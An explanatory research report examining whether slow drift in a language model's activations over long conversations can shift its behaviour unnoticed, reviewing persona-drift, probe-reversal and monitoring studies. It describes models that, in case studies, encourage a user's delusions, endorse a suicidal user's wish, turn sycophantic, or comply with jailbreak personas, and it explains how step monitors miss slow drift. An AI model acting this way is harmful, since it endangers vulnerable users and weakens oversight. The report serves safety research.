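# Can slow changes in a language model's internal representations over a long context shift its behaviour unnoticed?

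## What can change inside a model during a long conversation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers produced by training, and on its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces the next token, including its own earlier replies. There is also some randomness in how each token is chosen. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but the context grows with every turn (a user message and the model's reply), so the same question can get a different answer on turn 80 than on turn 1.

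People usually want a model to change as a conversation goes on. A model that has read a user's code should answer differently from one that hasn't. The worry is that many small changes could add up to one nobody chose, with each too small for a check to detect. Representation drift is a sustained change over turns in the model's internal numbers, or in what those numbers stand for. Behavioural drift is a sustained change in what the model says or does when given the same question or task. Representation drift can happen without behavioural drift, but not the reverse, because the internal numbers produce the words. The internal change behind a behavioural drift may well be in a part of the model nobody was checking.

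### What the laboratories have reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that some of the model's safety training may "degrade" in long ones. When a user mentions suicidal intent, for instance, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The word "degrade" is a little misleading, because the training's effect on the output weakens only in that context. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and a new conversation with the same model starts from the same place as before.

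Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, chosen because the models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell from these figures how many failures remain. The company still called risk that only becomes clear over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

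These statements mix two different failures. In the hotline example, the model's behaviour changes when it should have stayed the same. In many of the 2026 cases, the model fails to adjust when the user's earlier messages have changed what a later request means. Only the first failure is the kind of drift this report examines, but a test that scores whole conversations will usually count both.

In figures Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages about suicide or self-harm that involved clear risk, and 86% of the time in multi-turn tests. The older Opus 4.1 fell from 97.2% to 56%. These results are hard to compare because the multi-turn tests also grade other things, such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so the whole gap can't be attributed to length. In a more relevant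 test, Anthropic had newer models take over real conversations with older models partway through, including some that had gone badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the self-harm cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. On a similar test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, which Anthropic attributed partly to a trade-off with warmth. The company compared the task to "steering a ship that's already moving", because the model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it.

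OpenAI uses much the same method. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, its offline safety tests are typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behaviour from past models. These tests measure whether a model can recover from undesired behaviour already in the conversation, but they can't show how a model starts behaving that way by itself.

The newest statements are about testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design and report such tests. According to a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*,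 a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic therefore has one model play the user, lets the conversation develop, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

All of this concerns output. None of these figures comes from looking inside a model.

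### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates that vector in two stages: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector on its own.

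Attention is where the earlier conversation enters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, describe three steps. The model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to get attention scores. Then it uses the scores to combine the values. In symbols, for the token at position i:

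output at i = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all positions j up to i

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives. The shares add up to one, so any share given to new text reduces the share left for old text. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions at the start of the context) is still in the context on turn 80, but it shares that context with far more text.

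Both stages add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), the vector x becomes x plus the attention outputs, and then that sum plus the output of the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, an idea that the research group Bau Lab credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In most work on drift, it is the state of the residual stream after that layer.

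Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations don't change as the conversation continues. The word "hello" on turn 1 has the same activations when the conversation is 80 turns old. Drift is therefore a difference between activations the model computes at different points in the text, and measuring it requires those points to be comparable.

The model has no memory of its own in which changes could accumulate during a conversation. It appears to remember because, as *SwiftCache* (2026), a paper on serving systems, describes it, a conversation is a sequence of independent requests, each containing all the previous content plus the new message. *PATTON* (2026) gives the input at turn N+1 as q₁r₁q₂r₂…q_N r_N q_{N+1}, where qᵢ is the user's i-th message and rᵢ is the reply.

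To avoid recomputing all of that for every message, servers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Two requests that begin with the same tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens, so the server can reuse them. If it runs out of room and discards part of the cache, it computes that part again from the text. The cache is often short-lived. In the business traffic that Wang and colleagues recorded at Alibaba's cloud service, 99% of cached entries had a useful life of 97 seconds or less. Discarding the cache only adds computing time, because the weights and the transcript are enough to reconstruct every activation, apart from rounding differences.

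So drift over a conversation is a change in what the context produces, not in the model's weights, and it ends when the context does. Products with a memory feature are only a partial exception, because they put text from earlier conversations into the new context. One example is the short "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced in 2026, which are factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk.

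Experimental evidence supports the view that the text of a conversation alone can change a model's activations, even if the model wrote none of it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 transcripts of conversations it had taken no part in. Its activations changed in much the same way as when the researchers held a similar conversation with it directly.

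### Directions, projections and probes

People can't directly interpret the thousands of numbers in an activation. Much interpretability research relies on the finding that certain properties, such as whether a statement is factual, vary roughly along a line, called a direction, in activation space. A projection is a single number that measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the direction be u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the activation be h = (3, 1). The projection is the sum of the products:

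u · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The activation (7, −2) has the same projection onto this direction, 4.2 − 1.6 = 2.6, even though it is 5 units away from the previous activation.

To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Lampinen and colleagues wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave Gemma each question with both possible answers already filled in. They recorded the residual stream at the "Yes" or "No" token after each layer, and fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was factual, keeping the other 10% for testing. The regression learns one weight for each number in the activation, and those weights are the direction. Their summary measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false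 one, summed over all questions. A positive margin means that the probe still scores true answers higher overall, and a negative margin means that it scores false answers higher. The margin did become negative in some conversations, for questions close to the topic.

A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Researchers test whether the direction affects the model's output by steering, which means adding a vector along that direction to the activations. Adding 2u to the activation (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises its projection onto u from 2.6 to 4.6. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same vector can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a steering result from turn 1 may not hold at turn 40.

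Text embeddings differ from activations, though the two are easy to confuse. A text embedding is a vector that a separate model assigns to a finished piece of text. It measures output, so researchers can compute it even for a model whose internals they can't access. Embeddings can also miss small changes that matter. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) points out that replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a request barely changes the embedding, though it can make a stored answer wrong. A conversation's embeddings can therefore stay nearly the same while its answers go from right to wrong.

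### Three measures of change

Let hₜ be an activation that stands for the state after turn t. The cleanest choice is to put one fixed question to the model after every turn, on a copy of the conversation so that the question itself leaves no trace, and to read the same layer at the same token each time. With any other choice, much of the difference between turns will simply reflect different words. Three quantities are then worth keeping apart:

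- distance from the previous turn: sₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖
- distance from the first turn: Dₜ = ‖hₜ − h₁‖
- change along a chosen direction: pₜ = u · (hₜ − h₁)

The double bars mean straight-line length. As before, h₁ = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). If the activation moves by exactly 0.1 per turn for 50 turns, its final position depends entirely on the directions of those steps.

| Path from turn 1 to turn 51 | Distance from previous turn | Distance from first turn | Change along u |
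|---|---|---|---|
| Every step along u, ending at (6, 5) | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Every step at right angles to u, ending at (7, −2) | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Back and forth, ending at (3, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The distance from the previous turn is the same in all three rows, so monitoring only that distance can't tell them apart. If no step exceeds ε, Dₜ can still reach (t − 1)ε, but no more. Steps of 0.1 in random directions typically give an intermediate distance of about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7, after 50 turns.

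*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured activations along ordinary text and found that their statistics change with position. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. It is therefore normal for activations to move some distance from their values in the first turn, and a monitor that treats all of that distance as a warning will mostly be measuring the length of the text. The paper also splits each activation into a slow part, which is predictable from the context, and a fast part, which carries what is new at that token. If gradual drift exists, the slow part is the natural place to look for it, and most of the noise hiding it would come from the fast part.

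### The three claims

The idea that slow internal change could shift behaviour unnoticed is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Activations move gradually as the conversation grows.
2. The movement alters behaviour.
3. No single step of it is detectable.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. The first fails if one or two messages cause most of the change. The change was hardly gradual in a warm-up test by Lampinen and colleagues, where a single instruction that today was "opposite day" blurred the probe's separation of true and false, and a few examples then reversed it. The second fails if the movement is large but in a direction that doesn't affect the output, as in the middle row of the table. Researchers therefore choose directions with a plausible link to behaviour, such as factuality, or distance from the assistant character that the model normally plays.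 Even then, activations and answers may change together without the measured direction being the cause, and researchers usually check this by steering.

The third claim, that the drift is undetectable, means nothing until someone specifies the detector and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it alarms when nothing has changed. Suppose that in ordinary conversation the projection varies independently at every turn with a standard deviation of 1, and that drift adds 0.1 per turn. A step monitor alarms when the projection rises too much from one turn to the next. To alarm on only 1% of ordinary turns, it must ignore any rise below about 3.3. The drift then increases its alarm rate only from 1% to 1.2%, so the monitor is practically useless for detecting it. A level monitor compares the current projection with a fixed reference. With turn 1 as the reference and the same threshold, it has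 about an 89% chance of detecting the same drift at turn 51. Statistical tests that add up weak evidence over many turns can do better still.

The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per turn or per conversation. Even one false alarm per hundred turns would produce at least one alarm in roughly 40% of ordinary 50-turn conversations, if the alarms were independent.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) states its result properly, giving the detector, the classifier it was compared with and the false-positive rate. After each response, a short added instruction has Claude assess the safety of the conversation so far. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the key-value cache. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful,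 and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The result is limited because a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier fails to flag doesn't count as a miss.

The false-alarm rate matters even more when real cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compared detecting them to screening for a rare disease. If a detector caught all 100 real cases in a million messages but also flagged 1% of the other messages, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for each real case.

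A detector may catch a long slide into harmful behaviour. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines over a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation.

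## Movement away from the assistant character

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, and so learns to write as many kinds of speaker. Further training teaches it to answer as one particular speaker, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. If a long conversation moves the model away from that character, the safe behaviour that came with it may weaken too. Distance from the assistant character is therefore a good candidate for an internal change that affects behaviour.

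In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this distance in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They call movement away from the assistant "persona drift". They needed models whose activations they could read, so none of the three was a frontier model even when the study came out.

### Building the axis

The researchers started with 275 roles, from editor and analyst to ghost and hive. For each role, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts telling the model to play it. They combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model then sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it.

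A role vector is the average activation over all the tokens in the answers that played the role, usually taken at the model's middle layer. Fully and partly played versions of a role got separate vectors, and the researchers dropped any version with fewer than ten answers. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is the difference between two averages:

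v = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

The higher the projection onto v, the more the model's activations look like those of its default character rather than those of the average role.

Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the direction is important in the model. Two checks suggest that it is. The first was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The role vectors varied most along a line with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and characters like bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this line. At the middle layer, the line had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

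The second check, steering, showed that the direction affects what the models write. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced the harmful answers significantly, and pushing them the other way increased them slightly.

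All the role directions together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations across ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects the topic and wording.

### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

To see whether models move along the axis during a conversation, the researchers had another model play the user in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. In each domain, five user characters had 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user. The model under test had no system prompt.

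The models drifted much further from the assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding and writing ones, where they drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. This held for all three models and all three simulated users, although Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved further in philosophy than in therapy.

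The users weren't trying to jailbreak the model, but they weren't quite ordinary. They were told the purpose of the conversation was to evoke "interesting persona behavior", and one of the philosophy users was a media artist who treats chats as collaborative world-building. People read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural. Lu and colleagues accept that the conversations may still not be fully realistic, and recommend repeating the study with human users.

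The curves for the four domains can't establish that the movement was gradual, because each point is an average over many conversations. Anthropic's summary of the research nevertheless describes the models as steadily drifting away. Suppose every conversation starts at a projection of 10 and falls to 0 in a single jump, which is equally likely to come at any turn from 2 to 15. The average then falls in a straight line by about 0.7 per turn. At turn 8 it is 5, although no conversation is ever at 5. A step monitor would easily catch every jump, but anyone looking at the average would think there were only small steps.

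The average can also fall even if no conversation moves. Each point averages only the conversations that reached that turn, and the researchers kept any turn with at least ten. If conversations near the assistant end tend to finish sooner, their absence will lower the later points. Some of the gap between domains may also exist from the start, rather than result from drift. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the main direction from the principal component analysis, therapy and philosophy conversations sometimes began at lower values.

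Lu and colleagues plot four conversations as case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress becomes attached to Llama. The projection slowly falls, and Llama eventually endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen drifts slowly while encouraging a user to withdraw from other people. In a third, a user pushes Qwen to agree that it is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but later tells the user, whose family is worried, "You're touching the edges of something real". The fourth starts with a jailbreak, so the projection is low from the first turn.

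The slow declines are the study's best evidence that a model can move gradually away from the assistant character within a single conversation. But the researchers designed these conversations to resemble ones that might go wrong, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show how large the steps were compared with normal variation between turns, which a step monitor has to account for.

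### What the latest message explains

The most directly relevant result on gradual accumulation is a regression by Lu and colleagues. Using about 15,000 user messages for each model, they turned each message into a text embedding and used it to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and how far that was from its previous reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, and less on where the model was before.

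We can compare two simple models of drift. Let pₜ be the projection of the reply at turn t and mₜ the user message just before it.

- Accumulation: pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + g(mₜ). Each message pushes the model some distance from wherever it was.
- No memory: pₜ = f(mₜ). Each message sets the position afresh.

Messages do not predict the change well, although they should if each one shifted the model's internal state from its previous position. The data fit the second explanation better. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which small shifts in that state accumulate regardless of what the user says next.

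But the 10% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the second model, the change is f(mₜ) − f(mₜ₋₁), and the regression included only the latest message. Suppose this message explains 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain only about 32% of the variance in the change. Successive messages in a real conversation are usually similar, which lowers the figure further, and a correlation of about 0.56 between their effects would bring it down to 10%. We should therefore expect a low figure from a model with no memory, but it doesn't rule out some memory.

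The high figure, 53% to 77%, is also hard to interpret because part of it could reflect differences between domains. One domain can supply at most 4,500 messages (100 conversations × 15 turns × 3 simulated users), so the 15,000 must come from several. The domains differ in their average position, and an embedding easily separates a coding question from an emotional confession. The figure could therefore be high even if the position drifted slowly within each therapy conversation. Running the regression within one domain, with the previous position as a second predictor, would help to separate this drift from the differences between domains.

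Lu and colleagues add their own caveat that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. I think this matters more than either statistical point, because it allows drift to build up even if the model has no memory.

A warm reply leads the user to confide more, which draws a warmer reply, and so on. The change then builds up in the transcript, and partly in the user, so some of it should be visible in the user's messages as well as in the activations.

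The jailbreak case study shows that recent messages can strongly affect the projection. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection started far from the assistant's range. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it was within the assistant's range again. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns. The return took several ordinary requests, so the older text evidently still had some effect.

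The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold for much longer sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real sessions with coding agents at different points and asked each copy the same unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. Another model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

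The gap was often there at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily with context length. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so a session's particular history probably isn't the cause. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model how to behave restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested, although control exchanges suggest that part of this effect is a general reset.

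Ding and colleagues measured only output, so their results don't show that activations moved along any axis. They also asked a different kind of question from Lu and colleagues, who measured replies to coding requests. Those requests themselves pull a model towards the assistant end of the axis, so a model could stay in range when answering them and still talk about itself differently when asked.

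### From position to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether moving away from the assistant character changes a model's behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, and followed each one with 440 harmful questions, one per run. They then compared the model's position on the first turn with how often it gave a harmful answer on the second.

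The further the model was from the assistant, the more often it gave harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52), so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the harmful-answer rate. Much of the rest depends on the role. For example, a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a high projection is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a low one is that it is unsafe.

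In this two-turn test, an explicit instruction caused the movement. The instruction was still in the context when the model was asked the harmful question, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. The test also can't show whether a model that reaches the same position through 50 turns of small steps would behave the same way.

### Capping the position

Better evidence that the position itself matters comes from changing it. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which leaves an activation alone unless its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ, and otherwise raises the projection to τ:

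h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), as in the earlier example, and set τ = 4. The projection is 2.6, so the minimum is 2.6 − 4 = −1.4. Subtracting −1.4v means adding 1.4v, which gives (3.84, 2.12), with a projection of 4. The activation (6, 5) has a projection of 7.6, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. "Cap" is a slightly confusing name for a lower limit, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a "floor".

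Capping only one layer had no useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token. The researchers tried four thresholds and got the best trade-off from the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of answers, including the role-playing ones.

These settings cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Both figures are relative to a very high starting rate, so roughly a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers chose the settings based on their results on these same tests, so the effect on new jailbreaks could be smaller.

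The evidence for long conversations comes from the case studies, in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's messages as signs of serious distress. Four conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the low projections contributed to the harmful replies.

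Capping works regardless of step size because its formula does not depend on the previous turn. If the projection falls from 7.6 to 2.6, the cap raises it to 4, whether the fall happened in fifty steps of 0.1 or one step of 5. A level monitor also compares the projection with a threshold, but it raises an alarm instead of changing the activation.

The threshold used for capping wouldn't suit a monitor for drift. Lu and colleagues note that this threshold, the 25th percentile, is close to the average projection of a normal assistant answer. If normal answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold. That is tolerable for capping, because an answer slightly below the threshold gets only a small correction, but a monitor that flagged about half of normal answers would be useless. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a real-time signal of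 drift, but leave that to future work.

Capping also can't correct movement in other directions. It adds the same 1.4v to (3, 1) and (7, −2), the earlier pair with equal projections, so they stay as far apart as before. The angel and the demon are a real example, since they differ mostly in ways other than their distance from the assistant. A model could become more sycophantic or less accurate while staying at a normal point on the axis, and the axis itself could come to represent something else as the context grows. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the assistant.

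An axis built in English can understate movement in another language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. A movement of 1 along the Swahili axis therefore shows up as only 0.378 on the English one. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise explains little of the difference.

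Yoo and colleagues also found that the model's default state was below the English capping threshold in all 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore alter normal answers in those languages from the first turn. A monitor with the same threshold would flag a user's switch from English to Swahili as drift, even if the model's character hadn't changed.

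## When the same internal direction comes to mean something else

A projection is informative only while its direction keeps its meaning. An English assistant axis is a poor measure of a Swahili conversation from the first turn, but a direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. A direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start can later separate them with the two sides swapped. The main evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who worked mostly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

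### Fitting and scoring the direction

The researchers trained their classifier on yes/no questions with both answers filled in. If most of the true answers had been "Yes", it could have done well just by telling the words "Yes" and "No" apart. To prevent this, they had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They also removed ambiguous questions by hand. They trained the classifier only on generic questions, such as basic science, and kept questions about the topic of each conversation for testing.

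The margin is the classifier's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. In this example the questions and scores are invented, and a positive score means "probably factual":

| Question | Answer | Score at the start | Score after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have scientists measured energy flowing through chakras? | No (true) | 3 | −2 |
| | Yes (false) | −2 | 3 |
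| Is the power of chakras unproven? | Yes (true) | 2 | −1 |
| | No (false) | −1 | 2 |

At the start the margin is (3 + 2) + (2 + 1) = 8. After the conversation it is (−2 − 3) + (−1 − 2) = −8. The true and false answers are as far apart as before, so the activations still distinguish them, but the classifier now scores the false answers higher. The margin can also stay positive when one question flips. If only the second had flipped, the margin would be 5 − 3 = 2.

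### Opposite day

The opposite-day warm-up took three turns. The model gave a muddled reply to the user's announcement, then said in two examples that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The prompt reversed the classifier's reading and also cut Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions from 99% to 11.8%. A direction for ethics flipped too, and Qwen 3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

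One explanation is that the direction always represented the answer the model is expected to give, rather than the true answer. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so in an empty context the two are the same, and a classifier trained there could have learned either one. They differ on opposite day, when the model is expected to give the false answer.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier for the rest of the study. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and still labelled answers by whether they were factually correct. A classifier that had learned to detect the expected answer would get roughly half its training examples wrong.

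### Conversations that reversed the reading

The new direction still flipped. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One was part of a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They chose the second conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers than questions about machine consciousness.

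In both conversations, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
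| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Results on the generic questions were stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the classifier did best on those questions, including after these same conversations. But a comparison across layers supports the main result. At every layer where the classifier could detect factuality at all, starting at about layer 24 to 26, it did worse on the topic questions than on the generic ones.

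The reversal also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. An unsupervised method, which finds the direction without true/false labels, was no more robust. After a conversation, it often scored below chance on questions about the topic, and sometimes on generic questions too.

Fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. The margin barely moved when Gemma's context included a story, written at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more with a story about a language model becoming conscious. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. That may be because the smallest model is worse at using its context, so a small model's stability isn't necessarily a sign of safety.

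The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers tested this with a different direction, read just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Adding it in an empty context made "Yes" more likely, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "No" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, it kept roughly its original effect, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

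### How fast it flipped

The clearest timing evidence points to fast changes. In the opposite day test, the change took three turns. In another test, Gemma's context was a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the reading swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin on generic questions, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

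It is less clear whether the change is gradual in the two main conversations. Lampinen and colleagues describe them as moving consistently in one direction, which is consistent with a gradual change. But summing over questions can hide sudden jumps, just as averaging over conversations can, so only a separate curve for each question would show whether the change is gradual.

So the study shows that a direction can reverse over a conversation, but not that it reverses in steps too small to detect. In its fastest cases the change was abrupt, and anyone who asked the model the same topic questions after every turn would easily have seen the swings during the argument.

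### Role-play, belief or the wrong label

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adjust to the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge or "beliefs" don't fundamentally change. The argument supports this because the representations reverse whenever the other side speaks, which a settled belief shouldn't do. The quick partial recovery and the weak effect of stories, where the model is an author rather than a character, also support it.

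*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) complicates this. It had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested it on claims those people would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. With a detailed system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test, but a truth probe's readings barely changed. Giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers also had little effect on the readings. Larger shifts came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. Unlike a conversation, this training changes the model's weights. It raised the readings for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average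 for true ones.

A role barely changed the truth reading in Sturgeon and colleagues' study but reversed it in Lampinen and colleagues'. Sturgeon and colleagues read statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's turn. The content of the context may matter more. A biography of Darwin identifies the speaker, while the chakras conversation is full of claims about chakras, which were also the topic of the test questions. An experiment that varied the speaker's identity and the claims separately could settle this.

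The direction may also have kept its meaning, and researchers may have given it the wrong name. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on three models, including Gemma 3 27B, that were playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicted with one of three things it usually goes with: how likely the answer is, whether it follows instructions, and what the character believes. Every probe failed at least one of these tests.

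The opposite-day training rules out the first two, at least for that prompt, because the true answer there is both unlikely and against instructions. It doesn't rule out the third, because someone playing opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun. A direction for "what the current speaker believes" would therefore fit all of the training data, and it would reverse in a conversation where the speaker believes in chakras. On this reading, the direction measured the speaker's beliefs throughout, not factuality.

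Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that were true but broke an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated truth from falsehood best in the role-play data. This is some evidence for a more stable factuality direction, but their main test used character prompts rather than long conversations.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a game to make the labelling problem precise. A model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and must tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could have learned to detect either one. With a rival, they always differ, so if the probe ranks a random pair of rival trials with different bits correctly for truth with probability p, it ranks them correctly for the required answer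 with probability 1 − p.

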